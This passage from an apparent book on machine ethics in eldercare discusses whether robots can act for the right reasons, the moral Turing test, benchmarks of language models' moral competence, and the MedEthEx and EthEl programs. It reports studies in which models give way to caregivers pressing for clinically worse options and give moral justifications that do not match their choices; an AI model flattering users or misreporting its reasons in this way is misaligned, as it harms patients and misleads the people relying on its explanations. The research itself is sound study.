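Suppose that engineers improve the copying robot until, in every case that arises, it does only what an excellent nurse would do. Nobody could call it unreliable, but some philosophers would still object that it doesn't act for the right reasons.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed this argument in 2015 for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In outline, it has two premises:

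1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot take anything as a reason in the first place.

It is therefore wrong, other things being equal, to let a machine decide such matters. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, makes clear that Purves and his co-authors intend this to hold even if the machine's moral decisions are as good as a human's, before rejecting their argument as unsound. They accept that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

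Their main example is a sociopathic soldier, whom Dombrovszki (2021) describes in their own words in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He joins the army in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses only proportionate force, but he never sees the suffering he causes as a reason against anything. They argue that anyone who finds it troubling to send him to war should find it just as troubling to send an autonomous weapon.

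They also borrow an example from ordinary life. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while doing so to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The reason for an act seems to be part of what makes it the kind of act it is. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a similar case in a hospital, where a chief physician has ordered medication for an unwilling patient. The nurse knows that the drug isn't essential and declines to give it, out of concern for the patient's autonomy. The result for the patient would be the same if a nurse declined because the drug trolley was too far away, but few people would admire her for it.

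The soldier example is less helpful than it seems, because much of our unease about him may come from wondering what he would do without orders, which is a worry about reliability. To test the argument from moral worth, we have to stipulate that he will never do anything wrong in any situation. It is then harder to say how much of the unease remains.

People also act for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and that it is better to deploy machines that cannot act for the wrong ones. The same argument could be made for care robots, which need not have selfish desires, as Malle and Scheutz point out. But such a robot can still serve someone else's bad reasons if the hospital has set it to keep the number of recorded refusals low.

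Dombrovszki objects that in an army, responsibility lies with the commanders, so it may be enough that they give their orders with the right intention. By the same argument, a hospital robot wouldn't need good reasons as long as the people who deployed it had them. This is partly right. If a friend has flowers delivered to Mary to cheer her up, the gift is generous even if the courier delivers them only for the money. But the courier does not choose the flowers. When a robot decides by itself whether to accept a patient's refusal, nobody at the hospital has considered that patient's decision, so nobody there has accepted it for the right reason either.

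It is also unclear how many care decisions the argument covers. Purves and his co-authors hoped to exempt driverless cars because their purpose is peaceful and they rarely make life-and-death decisions. Dombrovszki replies that Purves and his co-authors never state how many lethal decisions are too many. Care robots resemble cars more than weapons in both respects, so a reminder to drink water is probably exempt. But Purves and his co-authors also want a high bar for any AI that could make morally serious decisions, and whether to report that a patient has refused a heart drug is surely such a decision.

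*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, bases a later version of the objection on respect. It suggests that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, so an army that sends a machine to kill them disrespects them. Hospitals can deal with this kind of worry more easily because patients, unlike enemy soldiers, can be asked whether they object to the machine.

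### Relying on appearances

Another reply to both arguments is that we judge other people by appearances too. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes that we ask how robots appear to us and what they do to us, instead of what kind of mind they have. A year later he applied this to emotions, arguing that robots that follow moral rules without emotion would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, but that engineers might one day build robots that learn to create the appearance of emotions and of being fully moral. He finds this less problematic than it sounds because human morality also relies on such appearances. Meacham and Studley say much the same of caring relationships.

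This has some force against the argument from moral worth. If we never verify that people act for the right reasons, it seems unfair to demand proof only from machines. Purves and his co-authors could answer that they don't need proof in each case, because they think machines cannot act for reasons at all. The dispute then returns to whether functional states like Misselhorn's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are enough for acting for reasons.

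The appeal to appearances is much weaker than the argument from reliability. A nurse's kind and attentive manner is evidence of how she will behave later, because in people such a manner usually develops along with some understanding of patients. Even so, hospitals check her licence and references. Engineers can produce the same manner in a machine without that understanding. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, users tend to see a language model as more human-like when it expresses emotions, offers personal views and sounds confident, particularly when it gives moral advice. These cues don't show whether the model would notice the wrong leaflet.

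The moral Turing test is a formal criterion based on appearances. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Fifty years later, Colin Allen and two colleagues suggested a version in which the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably identify it. Because judges might recognise a machine by its being more moral than the human, they also described a comparative version, in which judges decide which of the two is less moral and the machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the human.

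*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with a representative sample of 299 US adults. Participants who didn't know the source of each moral evaluation rated the model's as better than the human ones in almost every respect, including trustworthiness. But they did better than chance when asked to guess which evaluations were the computer's. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test and failed the original one, possibly because the higher quality of its answers gave it away. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* covers a comparison with a professional human adviser. May complains that findings like these have led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise, which nobody can yet test for.

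Critics of the moral Turing test also object that it rewards a machine for deceiving the judge, accepts poor reasoning if it is typical of humans, and gives engineers no incentive to make the machine better than people where it could be. These critics would prefer verification, which means building the system so that others can inspect how it reasons and check in advance that this reasoning determines what it does. The tracking robot would suit this approach fairly well because it has an explicit list of what the patient must understand. A large language model would be much harder to verify.

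Both robots would probably pass a moral Turing test based on Monday's conversation. The copying robot might well pass on Thursday's too, because a judge who read the transcript would see a thoughtful patient and a courteous robot that respected her wishes. The judge would need to know about the leaflet to see the mistake.

### The charge of moral fakery

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes judging systems based on language models by what they reliably do. He expects critics to call this "moral fakery", since such a system is like an actor who plays a virtuous man without being one. Brophy accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that safe and fair behaviour matters most in high-stakes settings, and that requiring genuine understanding would rule out most advanced AI, including systems already in use.

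Brophy's most interesting reply compares language models with humans. Research in moral psychology, including work by Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, suggests that people often reach a moral judgement intuitively and construct the reasons afterwards. A nurse may accept a patient's refusal because it feels right, and mention autonomy only when somebody asks her why. If human justification often works like this, a language model that does the same is not obviously doing something different in kind. Brophy uses the term "sound confabulation" for an explanation that may not reflect what caused a decision but still justifies it coherently and with good ethical reasoning.

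This is a good answer to anyone who holds robots to a standard that people fail to meet, but it doesn't make invented explanations harmless. Hospitals keep records and ask for second opinions partly because staff misremember why they did things. People also use explanations to predict what will happen next. Suppose the copying robot says it accepted a patient's refusal because she understood the drug. She did understand it, and that is a good justification. But a doctor who reads the explanation will wrongly conclude that the robot checks what patients understand, and will rely on it to do so with other patients.

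*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models give sophisticated moral justifications for choices that don't match them. It suggests that training may have taught these models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. People also justify their choices in this way, but that doesn't give a hospital a reason to accept the same fault in a robot.

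Brophy probably disagrees with Haas and colleagues less than their vocabulary suggests. His standard includes responsiveness to morally relevant factors and openness to correction, so the copying robot's behaviour on Thursday would count against it. He would call the tracking robot's responsiveness simulated, while Haas and colleagues might count it as part of moral competence, but both would have to look for it by checking how the robot's behaviour changes when the facts change. The actor comparison also depends on the word "reliably". An actor who knows only his lines can't play the nurse once a patient departs from the script, so he would need to understand a good deal about nursing to meet Brophy's condition.

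### What matters to a designer and to a patient

Reliability is the argument that matters to a designer, because it gives her a reason to prefer the tracking robot on Thursday and to worry about what that robot would miss when the patient's husband is in the room. It also suggests next steps, such as planting false beliefs in tests and finding out which signs the robot depends on.

The argument from moral worth does little to help her choose between the two robots. If Purves and his co-authors are right, neither robot acts for reasons, and no improvement to the software described here would change that. If functional states are enough for acting on a reason, the tracking robot may have an advantage, but she already had grounds to build it. Moral worth might still affect which decisions a hospital gives to any robot.

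The patient with the wrong leaflet also needs reliability, because she is about to refuse a drug over a side effect it doesn't have. Once she knows the truth, she may want more. If she agrees with Malle and Scheutz that care can consist in how someone treats her, the tracking robot has given her some care. She may instead want her decision to matter to someone, which is a reason to care about moral worth, and the pharmacist who comes up to explain the mix-up could give her that.

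## How moral competence is tested in current AI systems

Planting a false belief, such as the one from the wrong leaflet, would show whether a robot checks what its patients understand. Most tests of language models are simpler. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the models' moral competence. Researchers asked for a verdict on a case in all but one of the papers, compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts, in 52, and asked the model to justify its verdict in only 33. Testing verdicts alone leaves the facsimile problem unsolved, because a model that answers "accept her refusal" can get full marks whether it based that answer on the patient's understanding of the drug or only on how calm she sounds.

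Other gaps matter even more in care. A robot often has to find something out before it acts, but only three of the papers examine whether a model recognises that it needs more information, probably because most tests allow just one reply. In 66 papers the cases are fixed, so newer models may have been trained on them. Nearly all the cases come with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gives the model a raw stream of information, and only five that use anything besides text.

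They also distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on that understanding. Their survey is mostly about understanding, and they warn that it doesn't predict action.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

In a test case about the refused antibiotic, a system might have to judge whether the robot should respect a competent patient's refusal on religious grounds. Whoever wrote the case has already decided that her competence and religion matter. In her room, the robot would find a woman refusing a drug, a television, some cold tea and a new packet of sleeping pills. It would have to work out for itself that the pills might matter and the tea doesn't.

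Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how well models do without this help. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, say how important each is, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information that might bear on it. Members of the public did the same tasks, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Several hundred other people compared pairs of answers on each of the five abilities.

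The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets, including the well-known one about a man who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. For the second, the researchers based 12 new cases on unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also included answers from professional philosophers. The table gives scores for identifying what matters, relative to the public's answers. A score of 0.33 means judges would prefer the model's answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%.

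| Model | Ready-made vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the ready-made vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did better on four. On the new vignettes, the models' main weakness was identifying which features to consider, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than the public at weighing the features they had found. None of the models differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at naming what further information was needed.

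The experiment doesn't establish why the models got worse. The new vignettes were unfamiliar and contained irrelevant details, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen the cases before, or the details may have distracted them. Distinguishing these explanations would require new vignettes without irrelevant details. The human answers were a demanding standard because they were the best of several, but this was true in both experiments. The philosophers did no better than the public, perhaps because they have no advantage at this task or because lay judges don't notice it.

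All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later models may well do better, since *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found in 2026 that leading models identified most of the considerations that people did. But that study made a different comparison, so the buried-facts experiment needs to be repeated with current models.

### Marks for the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models by scoring their written reasoning as well as their final answers. It has 1,000 scenarios. In about 59% of them the model advises someone, and in the rest it acts on its own, for instance as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all, and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checks which criteria the written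 reasoning meets.

The reasoning of 14 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families, met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of the criteria about logic, which concern how a model weighs considerations against each other. The averages for identifying considerations, reasoning clearly and giving helpful guidance were between 50% and 54%. In one scenario about AI support for mental health, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients.

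Part of the gap between harmlessness and logic may come from the scoring. A model can probably meet many of the harm criteria by leaving things out, but it has to write something to meet a logic criterion.

The test does avoid rewarding a particular verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, both sets scored about the same. This makes the test better suited than one with an answer key to cases where reasonable people disagree, such as the request for morphine.

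Larger models didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude Opus 4.1, on all five groups of criteria. Scores also had almost no correlation with results in mathematics or coding. In most families, though, the largest model came first once the scores were adjusted for length. Larger models may have lost points because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the test underrates models that act well but don't write out their reasoning.

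Scoring a model's reasoning could also overrate a model that writes well. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a shorter account also called *MoReBench*, point out that some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can hide illogical steps. Even after the adjustment for length, reasoning scores correlated only moderately with final-answer scores (0.47), and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model can also get credit for mentioning a patient's confusion even if it would have made the same decision without it. A contrast test that removed the confusion would show whether it affected the decision.

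### Who gets help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested language models in the role of a robot that can't help everyone at once. Three of their nine scenarios are about care. A therapy robot must choose between three residents with dementia and one, a companion robot between a child and a grandparent, and a rehabilitation robot between a chief executive and a homeless patient. The other six are about education and public services. In each scenario, the choice is between many people and few, young and old, or higher and lower status.

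The researchers wrote the scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with four styles of prompt, asking each question 100 times, which gave 57,600 decisions. They compared these with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to favour the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but more strongly in some countries than in others.

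The main measure, Kendall's tau, compares the order of the countries in the human data with their order in the model's answers. In the Moral Machine data, Americans favoured the larger group more strongly than Japanese people did. If a model also chooses the three residents more often in the American version, that pair of countries counts as a match. If it chooses them more often in the Japanese version, the pair counts as a mismatch, and a tie counts as neither. Tau is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

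Overall, tau was only 0.086. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, while GPT-4o was close to zero and DeepSeek R1 slightly below it. In about half of the sets of 100 decisions, the model made the same choice every time. GPT-4o nearly always put the lower-status person first in many of the care scenarios, but the higher-status person first in many of the service scenarios. Telling the models which country they were in made little difference on average. Adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered tau to −0.079. Adding examples of what people in that country tend to prefer raised it to 0.319, though a model that does well with such examples may just be following a hint.

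A higher tau isn't necessarily morally better. If people in one country favour chief executives over homeless patients more strongly than people elsewhere do, a hospital there shouldn't want its robot to copy them. Ng and Kasneci accept this and present the preferences as a description rather than a target. They also acknowledge that preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to therapy sessions. The arbitrary differences between models are more worrying for a hospital. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 nearly always helped the lower-status person and Gemini usually helped the higher-status one, so a patient's place in the queue could depend on which model the hospital had bought.

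### Medical dilemmas

Tests with medical cases also show how much depends on the choice of model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 25 physicians and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to 50 dilemmas written for the study. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When asked the same question ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where physicians disagreed.

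This comparison is slightly unfair, because each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked again. The researchers also used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gives to the four principles, and most models fell within the physicians' range. So a single model's priorities may be no more one-sided than a single doctor's. But a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another with different priorities, which is harder if every robot in the hospital runs on the same model.

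*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 60 yes-or-no dilemmas. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old model, endorsed the proposed action in 17% of its answers, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39% to 44%. The researchers didn't define correct answers, so a higher or lower endorsement rate isn't better in itself. The scenarios had a median length of 18 words, too short to include a fact that a model might overlook.

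Both tests also leave out much of what a care robot should do. Chandak and colleagues made it difficult to put off the decision or find a third option, because they wanted to measure which value takes priority when two conflict. But when a patient refuses an antibiotic, asking her why or calling her doctor is often better than accepting the refusal or arguing with it, and a robot could fail to ask even if its priorities exactly matched a good physician's.

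Most companies that build robots can't retrain the language model they use, but they can give it written instructions. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such instructions affect ten open models, which anyone can download and run. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles. Instructions based on the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health gave the best overall result for eight of the ten models on a set of 400 clinical dilemmas. But they lowered Llama 3 8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25.

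On the same dilemmas, a simple instruction to "first, do no harm" raised the score for avoiding harm in only five of the ten models and lowered the score for respecting autonomy in eight. Most of these changes were small. Still, developers of care robots often rely on such cautious instructions, and they may be making their robots a little less respectful of autonomy without making them safer.

These scores should also be read with some caution. The scoring criteria for autonomy and justice include whether an answer considers patients' preferences and access to care, which are also emphasized in the WHO guidance. A model could raise its score by mentioning them more often, whether or not it would treat anyone differently.

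Two Chinese projects test models against local standards. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports results for eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on 986 questions about China's rules on reproductive ethics. All eight were poor at citing the relevant rules and at expressing empathy. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes a test built on 12 kinds of high-risk clinical situation. Its developers use the weaknesses it reveals to create new training material, and report that this makes a model's ethical behaviour more reliable.

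### Pressure from the person who asks

A care robot will often take instructions from someone other than the patient, such as a nurse or a daughter, and that person may want the wrong thing. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents with dementia who want to leave will sit and wait there instead. Critics consider this deceptive, while defenders prefer it to sedating or restraining people. Kolb worded the question five ways, from a neutral version to a request from an experienced ward manager whose team had already approved the idea. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked all the answers, including its own, for seven points, such as whether they mentioned the deception and whether they recommended honest alternatives first.

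Between the neutral question and the ward manager's request, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 points to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Some of this drop is probably reasonable, because a request for help installing a bus stop calls for less discussion of ethics than a question about how professionals assess them. But Mistral Large left out nearly all of that discussion, and an adviser who helps to deceive residents should at least mention the ethics. The study was small, with one scenario and five answers per question from each model.

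In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and similar sources, a third each about older adults, children and animals. In each conversation, a simulated caregiver consults a model playing the doctor or vet. The medical facts stay the same, but in one version the caregiver just asks what to do, and in another the caregiver wants a clinically worse option. The last two columns of the table show how often advice that was appropriate at first had become inappropriate by the fifth exchange.

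| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Became inappropriate, neutral caregiver | Became inappropriate, caregiver wants a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

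Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 had given way in 7% of cases after one exchange and in 42% after two, so a test that stopped after the first answer would have missed most of these failures. The figures may be too high because a language model judged the conversations. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also found more failures under pressure, but the increase was 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for the automatic judge on the same conversations.

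The researchers also checked whether it mattered who asked for the worse option. In 112 of the cases about older adults, either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for it. Someone who responds to reasons should treat these requests differently, since a patient's wishes matter in a way that a son's convenience does not. The models gave way about equally often, with an increase of 35.4 percentage points for patients and 33.4 for their children. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, only 12.6% of the models' first inappropriate answers included a question about the patient's preferences or a suggestion to check them.

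An instruction to put the patient first helped somewhat. In the cases about children, it reduced failures under pressure from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are more competent, because hardly anyone has given the same test to several generations. The recent GPT and Gemini models in Mishra and colleagues' test usually start with good advice, but every model gave way more often under pressure. None of the medical tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence that very small models do worse is more consistent. Qwen 3 8B was the weakest in the table, and the two smallest models in Yang and colleagues' test had the lowest scores on clinical dilemmas before any instructions. This is a problem for patients who, as Misselhorn suggests, might want to keep their robot off the internet, since an offline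 robot may have to run on a small model.

### Training for the test

A model's score on a test may stop being informative once developers train the model on that test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments with older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model on similar dilemmas, it did better on the test but no better in separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing, even though giving advice is different from acting well oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

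This result is encouraging for designers because it suggests that a model can learn something more general than the answers to a test. It should also make hospitals wary of high scores on public tests. MoReBench keeps half its scenarios private for this reason, and a hospital could do the same with a few dozen cases from its own wards. The hospital would also have to check how a robot behaves on the ward, because the experiments didn't involve robots, and good advice in text may not carry over to physical actions.

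### From written cases to a patient's room

Even Ng and Kasneci's audit of social robots tested models through text, without a robot. The models received written descriptions of the residents, their distress and the consequences of each choice, and answered A or B. A real therapy robot would have to notice that four people need help, and judge how upset each of them is, before it had a dilemma to resolve. If it overlooked a quiet resident, it would leave her out of the decision, however it chose between helping the many and the few.

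Written tests also allow more time than a conversation with a patient. A model that writes several pages of reasoning may do well on a test, but a patient who has just said no won't wait for it to finish. Ng and Kasneci consider long reasoning impractical in spoken conversation. A robot might therefore have to use a faster model than the one that passed the test, or have the model reason less. Whether the robot's movements match the model's answer is also largely untested. A model may write that the robot should stop offering the tablet, while separate software keeps holding it out.

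Researchers could test much of this with an actor playing a patient in bed. The actor refuses a tablet in the same words each time, while the researchers change what the robot can see or hear. In one version, the actor's speech is slurred and there is a new packet of sleeping pills on the table. In another, the patient's husband answers for her, and in a third, only the curtains are different. The researchers record what the robot says, whether it calls anyone, and what it does with the tablet.

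If the robot misses the sleeping pills, researchers can give the same language model a written description of the room that lists the pills among the other objects. If the model now notices them, the problem is probably the robot's perception, and more moral training is unlikely to help. If it still misses them, the researchers can state outright that the patient took a new sleeping pill an hour ago and seems confused. If the model responds only to this last version, it has the weakness that Kilov and colleagues found, which better cameras won't fix.

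## Robots that weigh the duties of medical ethics

Some machines rely on a person to enter the morally relevant facts instead of finding them themselves. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built the best-known examples. From about 2005, they wrote a series of programs that weigh principles of medical ethics against each other, and eventually put one on a robot. They were trying to build what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent.

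*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, an early ethics program named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the effect will be, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each effect, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a reminder will very likely annoy a patient a little (−1 × 0.8) and may spare her a very bad night (+2 × 0.5). The reminder scores 0.2, so JEREMY recommends it over doing nothing, which scores 0.

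The Andersons abandoned this approach because it could justify killing one person to save five. Another problem, closer to everyday care, is that it considers a patient's refusal only in terms of the pleasure or displeasure that results.

### Duties that can give way

They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds us unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. A nurse who has promised to sit with one patient should break the promise if another patient stops breathing.

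Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and relied on intuition. As Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains, the Andersons worried that people would then emphasise whichever duty suits them. A tired nurse, for example, might easily conclude that respect for autonomy requires her to stop arguing with a patient. The Andersons' solution was to collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program work out a rule that fits them, and revise the rule if it gives the wrong answer in a new case.

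The first result was MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. MedEthEx uses three of the four principles of medical ethics as prima facie duties and leaves out justice. Each of the two actions gets a score for each duty:

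- For nonmaleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. A score of −1 or +1 stands for lesser harm, and 0 for none.
- For beneficence, the scale runs in the same way from losing a large improvement in the patient's quality of life to gaining one.
- For autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. The score of −2 is unused because nobody forces the treatment on the patient.

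A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain, the effects of drugs or irrational fears. The patient with the wrong leaflet did not make a fully autonomous decision because they lacked understanding, and neither did the one whose husband sat by the bed, because they were under outside pressure.

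Misselhorn scores the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic as follows:

| Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Go on persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If we simply added the scores, persuading would win by 1 to 0. MedEthEx doesn't add them, and it gives the opposite answer.

### A rule from four cases

Three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy make 18 possible case profiles. The Andersons and Armen trained MedEthEx on four of them, taking the correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The table shows the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again.

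| Training case | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
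| A patient, probably depressed, refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

No set of fixed weights can produce these four answers. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so 4*n* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Together, these conditions require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

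The program therefore used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules. It receives examples of a relation, some true and some false, and searches for conditions that cover all the true ones and none of the false ones. Here the relation was "this action is ethically preferable to that one". The training cases supplied four true examples, and swapping the two actions in each supplied four false ones. MedEthEx learned that an action is preferable if its scores, compared with the other action's, meet any of these conditions:

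- It is at least 3 better on autonomy.
- It is at most 1 worse on nonmaleficence, 3 worse on beneficence and 1 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

Anderson and colleagues write that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision "if it isn't fully autonomous" and there is "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence". Accepting the patient's refusal of the antibiotic scores 3 higher on autonomy than trying to persuade the patient, so it meets the first condition and MedEthEx selects that option.

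Later summaries sometimes change the rule. In Misselhorn's version, caregivers should override a patient's decision if doing so violates autonomy only slightly and the patient would otherwise suffer some harm or miss a great benefit. This version omits the question of whether the decision is fully autonomous. Under it, the worker would have to keep pressing the religious patient, because pressing her violates her autonomy only slightly and she may otherwise suffer some harm.

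The rule also gave the correct answer in the 14 profiles that MedEthEx had not seen. Eight of those answers are unsurprising because the profiles are fully autonomous refusals in which less is at stake than in the first training case. If a worker should accept such a refusal even when the patient will probably die, she should also accept it when he will only be uncomfortable. The rule is clear and plausible, and the Andersons believed that nobody had stated it before. But it only sorts 18 profiles by three facts, which somebody else has to establish.

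MedEthEx has a small part of moral decision making, in Malle and Scheutz's sense, and it can explain its advice truthfully because it can cite the conditions that settled the case and the training example behind them. Its explanations are tied more closely to its decisions than those of a robot whose language model explains what separate software did. But it cannot notice that something is morally wrong. It changes its advice for the right reason when a nurse records that the patient has become confused, but if she mistakes resignation for a considered choice, it will accept the refusal just as it would accept a considered one. A difference of one point on autonomy can decide whether anyone makes a further attempt to save a patient's life, so the nurse's judgement matters most. An interface can help by asking her questions and turning the answers into scores, but she still has to answer correctly.

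The available actions are also too crude. Telling the patient with the virus that the rumours are false would take a minute and would make his decision more autonomous by the program's definition, but the program scores it as a violation of his autonomy because it is another attempt to change his mind.

### EthEl and the missed dose

EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", applies this approach to medication reminders. It decides when to remind a patient and when to report that the patient hasn't taken the medication. According to Misselhorn, a doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to occur. They also enter the greatest benefit of taking the drug and how that benefit depends on time. EthEl then calculates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty as the hours pass.

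Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, illustrate this with a patient called Edith. An hour after a missed dose, she can still wait without harm, so a reminder scores 0 for nonmaleficence, 0 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. When missing the dose begins to threaten her health, the first two scores rise to +1 each, and later to +2, while autonomy stays at −1. EthEl leaves Edith alone at first and reminds her once the risk to her health is high enough. If she keeps refusing, EthEl weighs notifying someone against waiting in a similar way.

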